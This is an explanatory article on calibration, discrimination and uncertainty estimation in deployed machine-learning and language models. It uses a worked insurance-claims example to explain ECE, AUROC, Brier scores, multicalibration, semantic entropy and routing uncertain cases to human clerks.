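# Calibration and Managed Uncertainty in Deployed Machine Learning Systems

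## What a deployed model's confidence is for

Calibration is how closely the confidence attached to a model's outputs matches how often those outputs are correct. It matters because organisations now use models to read scans, write code and settle insurance claims, and every such model makes some mistakes. An operator who cannot remove the mistakes can still manage them by acting on some outputs, sending others to a person, and deciding in advance how much error to accept. To do this, the operator needs an estimate of which outputs are likely to be wrong.

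### An insurer and its claims

Suppose an insurer's system approves or rejects each incoming claim and is right on 80% of them. It can also pass a claim to a clerk, who is slower and costs more. This example is invented but close to practice. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* describes AI that finds savings and recoverable costs in insurance claims while people keep the authority to decide, which is a principle at the reinsurer Swiss Re.

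Suppose 1,000 claims arrive in a day and the clerks have time to review 400. At 80% accuracy, the system will get about 200 wrong, and the insurer would like the clerks to see those 200. The accuracy figure doesn't help find them, because it is the same for every claim. If the insurer picks 400 claims at random, the clerks will see about 80 of the wrong decisions and the other 120 will go out to customers.

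The system could also give each decision a confidence score from 0 to 1, meant to be the probability that the decision is correct. The day's claims might then fall into three groups.

| Confidence score | Claims | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| 0.65 | 200 | 130 | 70 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The system is still right on 800 claims out of 1,000. But if the insurer sends the two lower groups to the clerks, the clerks will see 170 of the 200 wrong decisions. They work the same hours as before and catch more than twice as many errors.

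Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, likewise argue that, of two models that are each right 90% of the time, the one whose confidence follows its correctness is much more useful, because its errors don't look identical to its correct answers. They also looked at the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave a calibration figure, although the report on the older GPT-4 did. They offer this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. Still, an insurer that builds on one of these models should expect to measure calibration itself.

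### Where a score can come from

Several kinds of model could do the insurer's work, and they yield scores in different ways.

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "approve" and "reject". It normally computes a probability for each class, and the probability of the class it picks is the confidence score. The score therefore requires no extra computation, but it is not guaranteed to be accurate.

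A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the token probability is the figure for the one it produced. Multiplying the token probabilities gives a probability for the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer (ten tokens at 0.95 each bring it down to 0.60), so researchers often adjust it for length. It depends on wording as well as content. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. A language model still divides its probability between them. A user can also ask the model how confident it is. The reply is a stated confidence, and it may not match the token probabilities.

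An agent is a language model set up to work through a task in many steps. It breaks a goal into a plan, calls outside tools, retrieves documents and keeps a memory of what it has done. An agent handling a car insurance claim might open the file, look up the policy, check a garage's price list, write to the customer and release the payment. If it misreads the date of the accident at the first step, every later step starts from the wrong date. Lin and colleagues therefore consider a confidence score on the final step alone too late, and want reliability estimated while the task is still running.

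### Calibration is a property of many outputs

If a model's scores are calibrated, about 80 of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8 should be correct, an example given by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The exact condition is that an output with a score of p has probability p of being correct, for every value p the score can take. The insurer's scores meet this condition, since 570 is 95% of 600, 130 is 65% of 200 and 100 is half of 200. This makes the scores usable, because a person who has only a calibrated forecast to go on does best to act as if it were the true probability, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) show in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*.

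Calibration describes groups of claims, not any single claim. A claim scored 0.95 was decided either correctly or incorrectly, so the 95% cannot be checked against that claim alone. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates the problem with life insurance. Nobody can measure the probability that a woman called Alice will die within a year, because she either will or will not. An insurer can only measure how often people like Alice die, and Alice belongs to many groups, such as women of her age, people with her blood pressure and people in her job. Each group gives a different figure. Two calibrated forecasters can therefore disagree about the same case. In Gopalan and Hu's example, one calibrated forecaster puts the chance of rain on a given day at 60% and another puts it at 30%. These forecasts do not contradict each other, because each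 figure is an average over a different set of days.

The same averaging can hide a score that is wrong for one type of claim. Suppose the 600 claims with a score of 0.95 consist of 500 car claims, of which the system got 485 right, and 100 flood claims, of which it got 85 right. It got 570 right in total, so the score is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole. But the system got only 85% of the flood claims right, and they account for half of the 30 errors despite being a sixth of the claims. Gopalan and Hu describe a medical version, in which a risk score is calibrated over all patients but wrong for the few with a particular medical history. They would not trust it to make decisions about those patients.

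Calibration is also a weak requirement. The system is right on 80% of claims, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every claim a score of 0.8, but the insurer would then be picking claims at random again. To be useful, a score must also rank correct decisions above incorrect ones, which is called discrimination. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) treats a still weaker condition, that the average forecast should match the overall rate of events, as a minimal "sanity check". Failing this check discredits the forecasts, but passing it does not show that the forecaster is doing everything right.

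*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that good calibration in the past is some reason to expect a small error on a single new prediction. It also suggests that people should justify and evaluate policies rather than single actions. This suits the insurer, which can defend a rule such as "send every claim below 0.9 to a clerk" by its results over thousands of claims, but has no comparable way to defend the model's confidence of 0.95 on one customer's claim.

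Checking forecasts in this way goes back to the weather service. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for rain forecasts, now called the Brier score, under which a forecaster gains nothing by claiming more certainty than his skill supports. In the 85 forecasts he examined, it rained on only about half of the occasions when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more. Guo and colleagues drew machine learning researchers' attention to calibration in 2017, when they found that neural networks had become more accurate than those of a decade earlier but much worse calibrated. One of their image classifiers had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%, as *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) recounts. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), however, found in *Revisiting the Calibration of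 Modern Neural Networks* that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, and traced much of the difference to their architecture. Overconfidence varies between designs, so a finding about one model is a poor guide to another.

### Two reasons for a low score

A score of 0.5 can mean that the system lacks knowledge or that the outcome is inherently random. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference with two questions that have the same possible answers: whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure of both, but a dictionary would settle the second question, while nothing settles the first until the coin lands. Uncertainty that more knowledge could remove, as with the word, is called epistemic,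 and uncertainty inherent in the case, as with the coin, is called aleatoric.

Both kinds of uncertainty occur among the claims with a score of 0.5. One customer's policy includes a clause that the insurer introduced last month and that is missing from the system's training data. Another customer has sent photographs of a swollen wooden floor. The photographs are equally consistent with a burst pipe, which the policy covers, and a slow leak, which it does not, and the builder has already thrown the old boards away.

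For the first claim, the remedy is to fetch the text of the clause or pass the claim to a clerk who knows it. Lin and colleagues recommend retrieval or deferral for missing knowledge, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add further training. The second claim is harder. Lin and colleagues recommend asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and the customer may remember when the damp appeared. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining. But if the customer doesn't remember, the clerk who receives the claim has the same photographs as the system and will do little better than guess. Escalation then costs more, and the insurer should not expect a more accurate decision, though it might still want a person to answer for it.

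A single confidence score cannot distinguish known randomness from ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two coins, one known to be fair and one about which nothing is known. Both get a probability of one half for heads. They note that the difference might not matter if a system had to decide every case immediately. It matters when someone can refuse a decision, delay it or gather more information, as an insurer with clerks can.

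The distinction is less firm than the coin example suggests. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, writing about structural engineering, make it depend on the modeller, calling an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatoric if not. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the division breaks down for chatbots. The uncertainty about the floor looks irreducible from the photographs alone, but becomes reducible once the system can ask the customer a question. Published definitions also contradict each other. If a learner has concluded that an event is either certain or impossible, but not which, its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under one definition and close to zero under another. The two kinds have also been hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which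 the two estimates rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

They still keep the terms as a convenient way to state what an uncertainty estimate is for, provided the user defines them. For the insurer, the useful question is whether it could look up, ask or learn anything, at a reasonable price, that would change this decision.

### Escalation and residual error

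Escalation means passing a case to a person or a stronger system instead of acting on the model's output. The usual rule is to escalate every case where the model's confidence falls below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the insurer escalates 400 claims and the system handles the other 600, so its coverage, the share of cases it handles without escalation, is 60%.

A low score is only one possible reason to refer a case to experts; disagreement between models is another. Roth and colleagues consider two models that fit the data about equally well and show how to correct them until they agree on nearly everyone. So few disputed cases remain that an organisation could afford to send them to a panel of experts.

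Some errors survive any such arrangement. Suppose the clerks get 5% of their claims wrong. They make 20 mistakes on the 400 claims they receive, and the system makes 30 on the 600 it keeps. These 50 wrong decisions are the residual error, the errors that remain after all safeguards have been applied. Without escalation there would be 200. Sending the clerks all 1,000 claims would still leave 50, because the system is already as accurate as they are on claims with a score of 0.95.

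The figure of 50 also depends on tomorrow's claims resembling those the insurer used to measure its scores. After a stormy winter, flood claims might outnumber car claims, and predictions scored at 0.95 would no longer be right 95% of the time. Such a change between the test data and the data the model meets in use is called distribution shift, and the scores may not reveal it.

The insurer still has three questions to answer. How well can the score be made to match real frequencies and to separate right decisions from wrong ones? How should the insurer use the score, including where to set the threshold and what to tell the clerk who receives a claim? Are 50 wrong decisions in 1,000 acceptable, when one may delay a refund and another may leave a family's house uninsured?

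## Calibration and discrimination: two ways a confidence score can be good

An insurer that uses confidence scores to decide which claims go to its clerks needs both calibration and discrimination. A score can have either property without the other, so researchers measure them separately.

### Definitions and formulas

Let c be the confidence score of an output, and let y be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. In these symbols, calibration means that, for every value p that the score takes,

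P(y = 1 | c = p) = p

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from this condition. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines it as the mean of |P(y = 1 | c) − c| over all outputs. Nobody can calculate that directly from test data in which almost every output has a score of its own, such as 0.9134, because a single output is either right or wrong. Analysts therefore group outputs with similar scores into bins. If bin k holds nₖ of the N outputs, with accuracy aₖ and average confidence cₖ, then

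ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, overconfident bins below it and underconfident bins above it.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Take one correct and one incorrect output at random, and call their scores c⁺ and c⁻. Then

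AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

An AUROC of 1 means every correct output has a higher score than every incorrect one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the order of the scores matters, so subtracting 0.1 from all of them does not change AUROC.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it.

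Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

### Three models on the same 100 claims

Suppose the insurer tests three models on the same 100 claims. All three make the same decisions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and they differ only in their confidence scores.

| Model | Confidence scores | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 on all 100 claims | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.95 on 80 claims (76 right), 0.20 on 20 claims (4 right) | 0 | 0.875 | 0.07 |
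| C | 0.99 on the same 80 claims, 0.90 on the same 20 | 0.172 | 0.875 | 0.169 |

Models A and B have an ECE of 0 because each score they assign equals the accuracy of the claims that receive it. Model C is overconfident by 0.04 on 80 claims and by 0.70 on the other 20, so its ECE is 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.172.

To calculate AUROC, the insurer can pair each of the 80 right decisions with each of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 1,600 pairs. Under Model B, the right decision has the higher score in 76 × 16 = 1,216 pairs. The scores tie in 368 pairs, which count half, so AUROC is (1,216 + 184) / 1,600 = 0.875. Model C ranks the claims in the same order, so it has the same AUROC. Under Model A every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

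Suppose the clerks have time to check 20 claims. Model A's scores give them no basis for choosing, so they would have to pick at random and would find about 4 wrong decisions. With Model B or Model C, the 20 lowest-scored claims include 16 wrong decisions. But if the insurer escalates only claims scored below 0.9, it will escalate none with Model C, and all 20 wrong decisions will reach customers.

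The insurer can easily repair Model C. Once it notices that decisions scored 0.90 are right only 20% of the time, it can replace 0.90 with 0.20 and 0.99 with 0.95, which produces Model B's scores. Replacing scores this way can't help Model A, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for escalation because its right and wrong decisions have the same score.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, found the same limit in real models. Grimbly gave seven language models exam questions in English and in 16 African languages and used their token probabilities as confidence scores. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Starting with the African-language questions it was most confident about, a model could answer 7.6% of them before its error rate exceeded its overall error rate in English. Recalibration, which adjusts scores to match observed frequencies,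 lowered the ECE in the African languages but left the 7.6% unchanged because it kept the answers in the same order. The 7.6% is also optimistic, because Grimbly chose the cut-off using the same answers used to measure the errors.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because it doesn't measure whether the numbers are meaningful. An insurer needs meaningful numbers to predict how many errors a threshold will let through. For escalation, though, poor ranking is the more serious defect, because relabelling the scores can't fix it.

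AUROC also depends on the test questions. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages, the AUROC gap almost disappeared, because confidence ranked answers poorly on hard English questions too. An insurer that measures AUROC on a mix of routine and difficult claims should expect a lower figure if it later gives the model only the difficult ones.

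### Why the Brier score rewards honest reports

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that a decision is right with probability q and reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when p = q.

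Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the insurer penalised the plain difference between confidence and outcome instead of its square. A forecaster who believed 0.8 would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 for reporting 1, so they would do better to claim certainty. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.16 for reporting 0.8 and 0.20 for reporting 1, so the forecaster does better to report what they believe.

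ECE is not a proper scoring rule, since a forecaster can reach an ECE of zero by always reporting the overall accuracy, as Model A does. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer et al., 2026) demonstrated this in a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each. The questions ranged evenly from trivial to impossible, so half of all answers were correct. A method that always gave a confidence of 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00, but a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. If an insurer paid a supplier for low ECE alone, the supplier could meet the target without learning anything about individual claims.

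### Splitting the Brier score into parts

A single Brier score doesn't show whether a model needs better calibration or better discrimination. Statisticians split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Let each bin hold the outputs with one particular score, and let a be the overall accuracy. Then

- reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / N)(cₖ − aₖ)², which measures miscalibration, so that despite its name a lower value is better;
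- resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N)(aₖ − a)², which measures how far the bins differ from one another in accuracy;
- uncertainty = a(1 − a), which depends only on how often the model is right.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.169 |

Models A and C have almost the same Brier score for different reasons. Model A has no resolution, while Model C has as much resolution as Model B but is so badly calibrated that it loses all the benefit. An insurer that chose by Brier score alone would pick Model A by a small margin, even though a simple correction would make Model C far better.

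The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores from different tasks hard to compare. A system that is right 99% of the time and always reports 0.99 has a Brier score of 0.0099, far lower than Model B's 0.07, but its constant report doesn't help find the errors. It is fairer to compare each Brier score with a(1 − a), the score that a constant, calibrated report would earn on the same task. Model B's score is less than half its baseline, while the 99% system's score equals its baseline.

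### Bins and sample size

ECE depends on the number of bins and where their edges lie, but its formula doesn't specify either, so two suppliers could report different values for the same model on the same test. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked language models to answer exam questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. For the same answers from GPT-5.2, the ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. Three values made up more than 80% of the model's stated confidences, so moving a bin edge slightly could shift a large share of the answers into a different bin.

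Small samples bias measured calibration error upward. Suppose a bin contains ten claims, each with a true 0.8 probability of being right. Exactly eight will be right only about 30% of the time. Any other result, too high or too low, counts as a calibration error, so the measured gap will average about 0.10 even for a perfectly calibrated score. With 1,000 claims in the bin, the average gap falls to about 0.01.

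More bins mean fewer claims in each, which inflates the measured ECE. Fewer bins can make it too low, because overconfident and underconfident claims in the same bin offset each other. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) analyses a version of ECE that squares the gaps. It shows that this binned measure tests a weaker condition than true calibration, and that finite-sample estimates of it are biased. The paper proposes a measure based on the ranking of scores as a closer approximation. An insurer that keeps to ECE should at least use the same bins and a similar number of claims when comparing models.

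### Errors that cancel

Suppose a fourth model, D, sorts the claims as Model B does but gives 0.85 to the 80 stronger claims and 0.60 to the 20 weaker ones. Its average confidence is 0.80, the same as its accuracy, so its ECE with a single bin would be 0. With a separate bin for each score, the ECE is 0.16, because the model is underconfident by 0.10 on the stronger claims and overconfident by 0.40 on the weaker ones.

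Real language models make this kind of error. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. They gave each model a person's sex and current age, then asked it to guess the person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probabilities came from US life tables. For the 1-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence rose as the task became easier, but not by enough. The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

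ECE would not reveal this pattern because it ignores the direction of each gap. Michael and colleagues therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. But that figure would be zero for Model D. A reliability diagram shows the size and direction of each gap, so it is worth checking one before relying on any summary number.

Errors can also cancel among outputs with the same score, and finer bins won't expose them. For example, the insurer's model was right less often on flood claims than on car claims with the same score of 0.95. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a larger gap in one model's answers to computer security questions. Among answers with a confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks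 almost perfect. They then read the chain of thought, the text the model writes while working towards an answer. Accuracy was 50.0% when the model had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% otherwise, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

Multicalibration is the requirement that a score be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even where the groups overlap. For a group g, Fedorova and colleagues measure the error as

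K(g) = Σₚ P(c = p | g) × (p − P(y = 1 | c = p, g))²

and require K(g) to be at most α / μ(g), where α is a tolerance and μ(g) is the group's share of all outputs. Take the insurer's 600 claims with a score of 0.95, and set α at 0.001. The 500 car claims, of which 97% were right, have an error of (0.95 − 0.97)² = 0.0004, well under their limit of 0.0012. The 100 flood claims, of which 85% were right, have an error of (0.95 − 0.85)² = 0.01, which exceeds their limit of 0.006, so the score fails.

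The limit is looser for smaller groups because they offer fewer examples to learn from. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proved that, for any collection of sufficiently large groups, some predictor meets the requirement and is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. The aim was to protect groups of people from discrimination in decisions such as lending.

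Splitting outputs into groups can also improve discrimination. When Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the chain of thought to groups based on topic, the Brier score on new questions fell by 4.5% to 15.0%, because answers that had shared a score could now have different ones. However, the calibration guarantee covers only the listed groups. A score could be calibrated for flood claims and for claims above £10,000 but still be badly wrong for flood claims above £10,000.

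### Answers in free text

All the measures above need a confidence score and a verdict of right or wrong for each output. Both are easy to get when the output is "approve" or "reject", but harder if the insurer's model writes letters in reply to customers' questions. One answer can have many wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that there are far too many possible strings of text to add up the probabilities of all the correct ones.

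One solution is to count meanings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) samples several answers to a question, reduces each to its meaning, and takes the share of the most common meaning as the confidence. If 14 of 20 sampled letters tell the customer the policy covers the damage, the prediction is "covered" and its confidence is 0.70. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses one batch of samples to choose the answer and a separate batch to measure how common it is. Using the same batch for both would overstate the confidence, because the most common answer in a small batch often leads partly by chance.

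Counting meanings works badly for questions with several correct answers. Suppose a customer asks for an example of an acceptable proof of purchase. The model may name a receipt in one sample, a bank statement in the next and a warranty card in another. All three answers are correct, but the differences between them look like uncertainty. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to show the model a set of candidate answers when asking it to check its own.

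Grading errors can also make a calibrated score look miscalibrated. Suppose the 100 outputs are letters with Model B's scores. Of the 80 letters scored at 0.95, 76 are correct, but a grader wrongly rejects 8 of those 76. The insurer will count only 68 of the 80 as correct, or 85%, and will measure an ECE of 0.08 when the true ECE is 0. Such mistakes are common in practice. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that exact matching against a reference text misses many correct answers, while language models that grade without a reference tend to accept wrong ones.

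Grading errors can change which confidence method looks best. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) showed that a researcher could improve a favoured method's ranking by picking a suitable grader. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) compared automatic graders with human annotators on 450 answers. Language-model graders agreed best with the annotators, and most of the older graders that measure word overlap or text similarity agreed poorly. An insurer that grades letters automatically should therefore have people mark a sample and check that the grader's errors are not concentrated among letters with high or low confidence scores.

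### This answer or the next one

A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. "The probability that the model is right" can then refer to the answer it has just given or to its success rate, the share of correct answers it would give if asked the same question many times. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "response calibration" for the match between confidence and the correctness of one answer, and "capability calibration" for the match between confidence and the success rate, μ.

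Suppose the model answers a customer's question correctly 60% of the time. The best possible confidence in its capability is 0.6. The best possible confidence in a particular letter is 1 if that letter is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a confidence of s, the expected Brier score against a single answer is

(s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

This is the equation from the proof above with μ in place of q. The first term is the capability error. The second is the variance of correctness across the model's answers to the same question. Yang and colleagues prove that the two kinds of Brier score differ by exactly this variance, averaged over the questions. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, μ is 0 or 1 and the variance is zero, so the two scores are equal.

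The choice of target affects how well a score predicts the outcome of repeated attempts. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question would succeed, which is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ, where μ is the model's success rate on that question. They used problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. For the model Qwen3-8B, predictions based on perfect knowledge of whether one sampled answer was right had a mean squared error that grew from 0.05 for one attempt to 0.15 for 64. The error of predictions based on the success rate stayed below 0.001. One wrong answer is a poor guide to 64 attempts because a model that succeeds a third of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 64.

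Capability can be measured for a single case, unlike Alice's probability of dying within a year. Yang and colleagues put each question to a model 100 times and counted the correct answers. This requires knowing the right answers, which an insurer will know for past questions but not for new ones.

Before any letter exists, the insurer needs an estimate of the model's capability to decide whether to give a question to this model, a stronger one or a clerk. Once the letter is ready to send, the insurer needs the probability that this letter is right, and a good estimate of capability may be little help. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, one method used the exact success rate for each question as its confidence in every answer to that question. Its AUROC of 0.83 and ECE of 0.01 look good, but an insurer could not have used it to choose between a right letter and a wrong letter to the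 same customer.

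## Estimating confidence from the model, from repeated answers and from outside

Before sending a letter, the insurer needs to estimate the probability that it is right. The insurer can ask the model how confident it is, but a stated confidence often has little to do with the answer. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested twelve models that accept images as well as text and found that 80.7% of their stated confidences were at the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong.

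The alternatives need different kinds of access to the model. A company that runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its own computers can inspect everything the model computes, while a company that buys answers from a supplier often receives only text. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) notes that methods which need only text are often the only option for commercial models. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) adds that suppliers increasingly hide even the token probabilities.

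### Token and sequence probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so by the end of a letter the raw material for a score already exists. If the letter consists of tokens s₁ to s_N and answers a question x, then

log P(letter | x) = Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Researchers often divide the sum by N to adjust for length. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

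Averaging can also hide the token that matters. Suppose a 20-token letter tells a customer that her excess, the part of a claim she pays herself, is £250. The model gave the token "250" a probability of 0.50 and each of the other 19 tokens a probability of 0.99. The product of these probabilities is 0.41. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 0.96, which looks safe even though the figure the customer will act on had a probability of only 0.50. The lowest token probability is more informative here. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation* similarly found that, in real models, the most uncertain token in an answer was a better guide than the average over all its tokens.

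Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, but the supplier has to provide them. If it doesn't, the insurer could run the finished letter through an open-weight model and use that model's probabilities instead. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, which may differ from the first model's.

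The method works best when each possible answer is a single token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and found that the largest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the letters. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. An insurer can use the lettered format for a decision to approve or reject, but not for a letter to a customer, which could be worded in too many ways.

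Difficult questions are a more serious problem. Hayes and colleagues measured the token probabilities of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on hard questions in science, mathematics and other fields. The average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.413, so correct answers tended to score lower than incorrect ones. The summed log-probability did little better than chance, at 0.521.

### The probability of "true"

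Kadavath and colleagues turn any free-text answer into a question with two lettered options. The model first writes an answer. The user then shows the model the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score, P(True), is the probability the model puts on "A". The model doesn't write a number, as it does when it states its confidence. Wording also affects the score less, since the model can put a high probability on "true" however the answer is phrased.

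The largest model tested had 52 billion parameters. Without any examples in the prompt, its P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding up to 20 graded examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on short-answer questions and less on programming and multi-step mathematics. Models of every size separated right answers from wrong ones more easily when a smaller model had written them. A model is therefore at a disadvantage when it grades its own answers, because it rates its own mistakes as plausible.

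P(True) requires one extra call to the model and the probability of one token. The version that worked best also requires several sampled answers and a set of graded examples.

In later tests, P(True) has often ranked answers well while giving confidence scores that are far too high. Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding*, compared seven methods on five open-weight models that answered questions about financial charts and documents. On one set of questions, P(True) had the highest AUROC in both English (0.737) and Chinese (0.774). But its ECE was between 0.285 and 0.353 across the four test conditions, and between 35% and 47% of the wrong answers had a P(True) above 0.8. An insurer that acted on every answer above 0.8 would act on all of those wrong answers.

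### Agreement among repeated answers

If the insurer asks the same question ten times and gets ten letters with the same meaning, it has some reason to trust them. The share of letters with the most common meaning is one way to score this. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed to detect unreliable answers, uses the whole spread of meanings. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
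2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, given the question. A language model, or a smaller model trained to judge implication, makes this check.
3. Let pₖ be the share of answers in group k, and calculate H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ.

Suppose a customer asks whether her policy covers a damaged floor, and the model writes ten letters in reply.

| What the ten letters tell her | Shares | Semantic entropy |
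|---|---|---|
| All ten: covered | 1 | 0 |
| Seven: covered; three: not covered | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.61 |
| Seven: covered; two: not covered; one: covered in part | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Ten different things | 0.1 each | 2.30 |

In the third row, the calculation is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.80. The largest share is 0.7 in both the second and third rows, but the entropy is higher in the third because the remaining letters are split between two meanings. Without the grouping step, ten letters that all mean "covered" but are worded differently would have an entropy of 2.30 instead of 0. Entropy isn't a probability, so the insurer must still convert it before using it as a confidence score.

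This version needs only text. When token probabilities are available, the insurer can weight each group by the total probability of its answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting worked about as well.

They tested the method on 30 combinations of model and task, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, search queries and mathematical word problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Newer results on other kinds of model are broadly similar. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation*, a variant of semantic entropy that measures degrees of similarity between answers had the best AUROC for 11 of the 12 models. P(True) came second and did about as well on the largest models, while the best token-level method scored 0.04 to 0.09 below the top method. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026)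 reports a similar order for models that process audio, though the order is less stable on tests of trustworthiness.

Two versions of a long letter may agree on some claims and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered every question three more times, and each claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. An insurer could score the excess, the deadline and the decision on cover separately in the same way, so a clerk would know which sentence to check.

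Agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If the insurer's model learned the excess from an outdated policy, all ten letters may give the same wrong figure, for a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore present their method as a test only for confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests recording token probabilities as well, because a model could in principle repeat a wrong answer while giving it a low probability.

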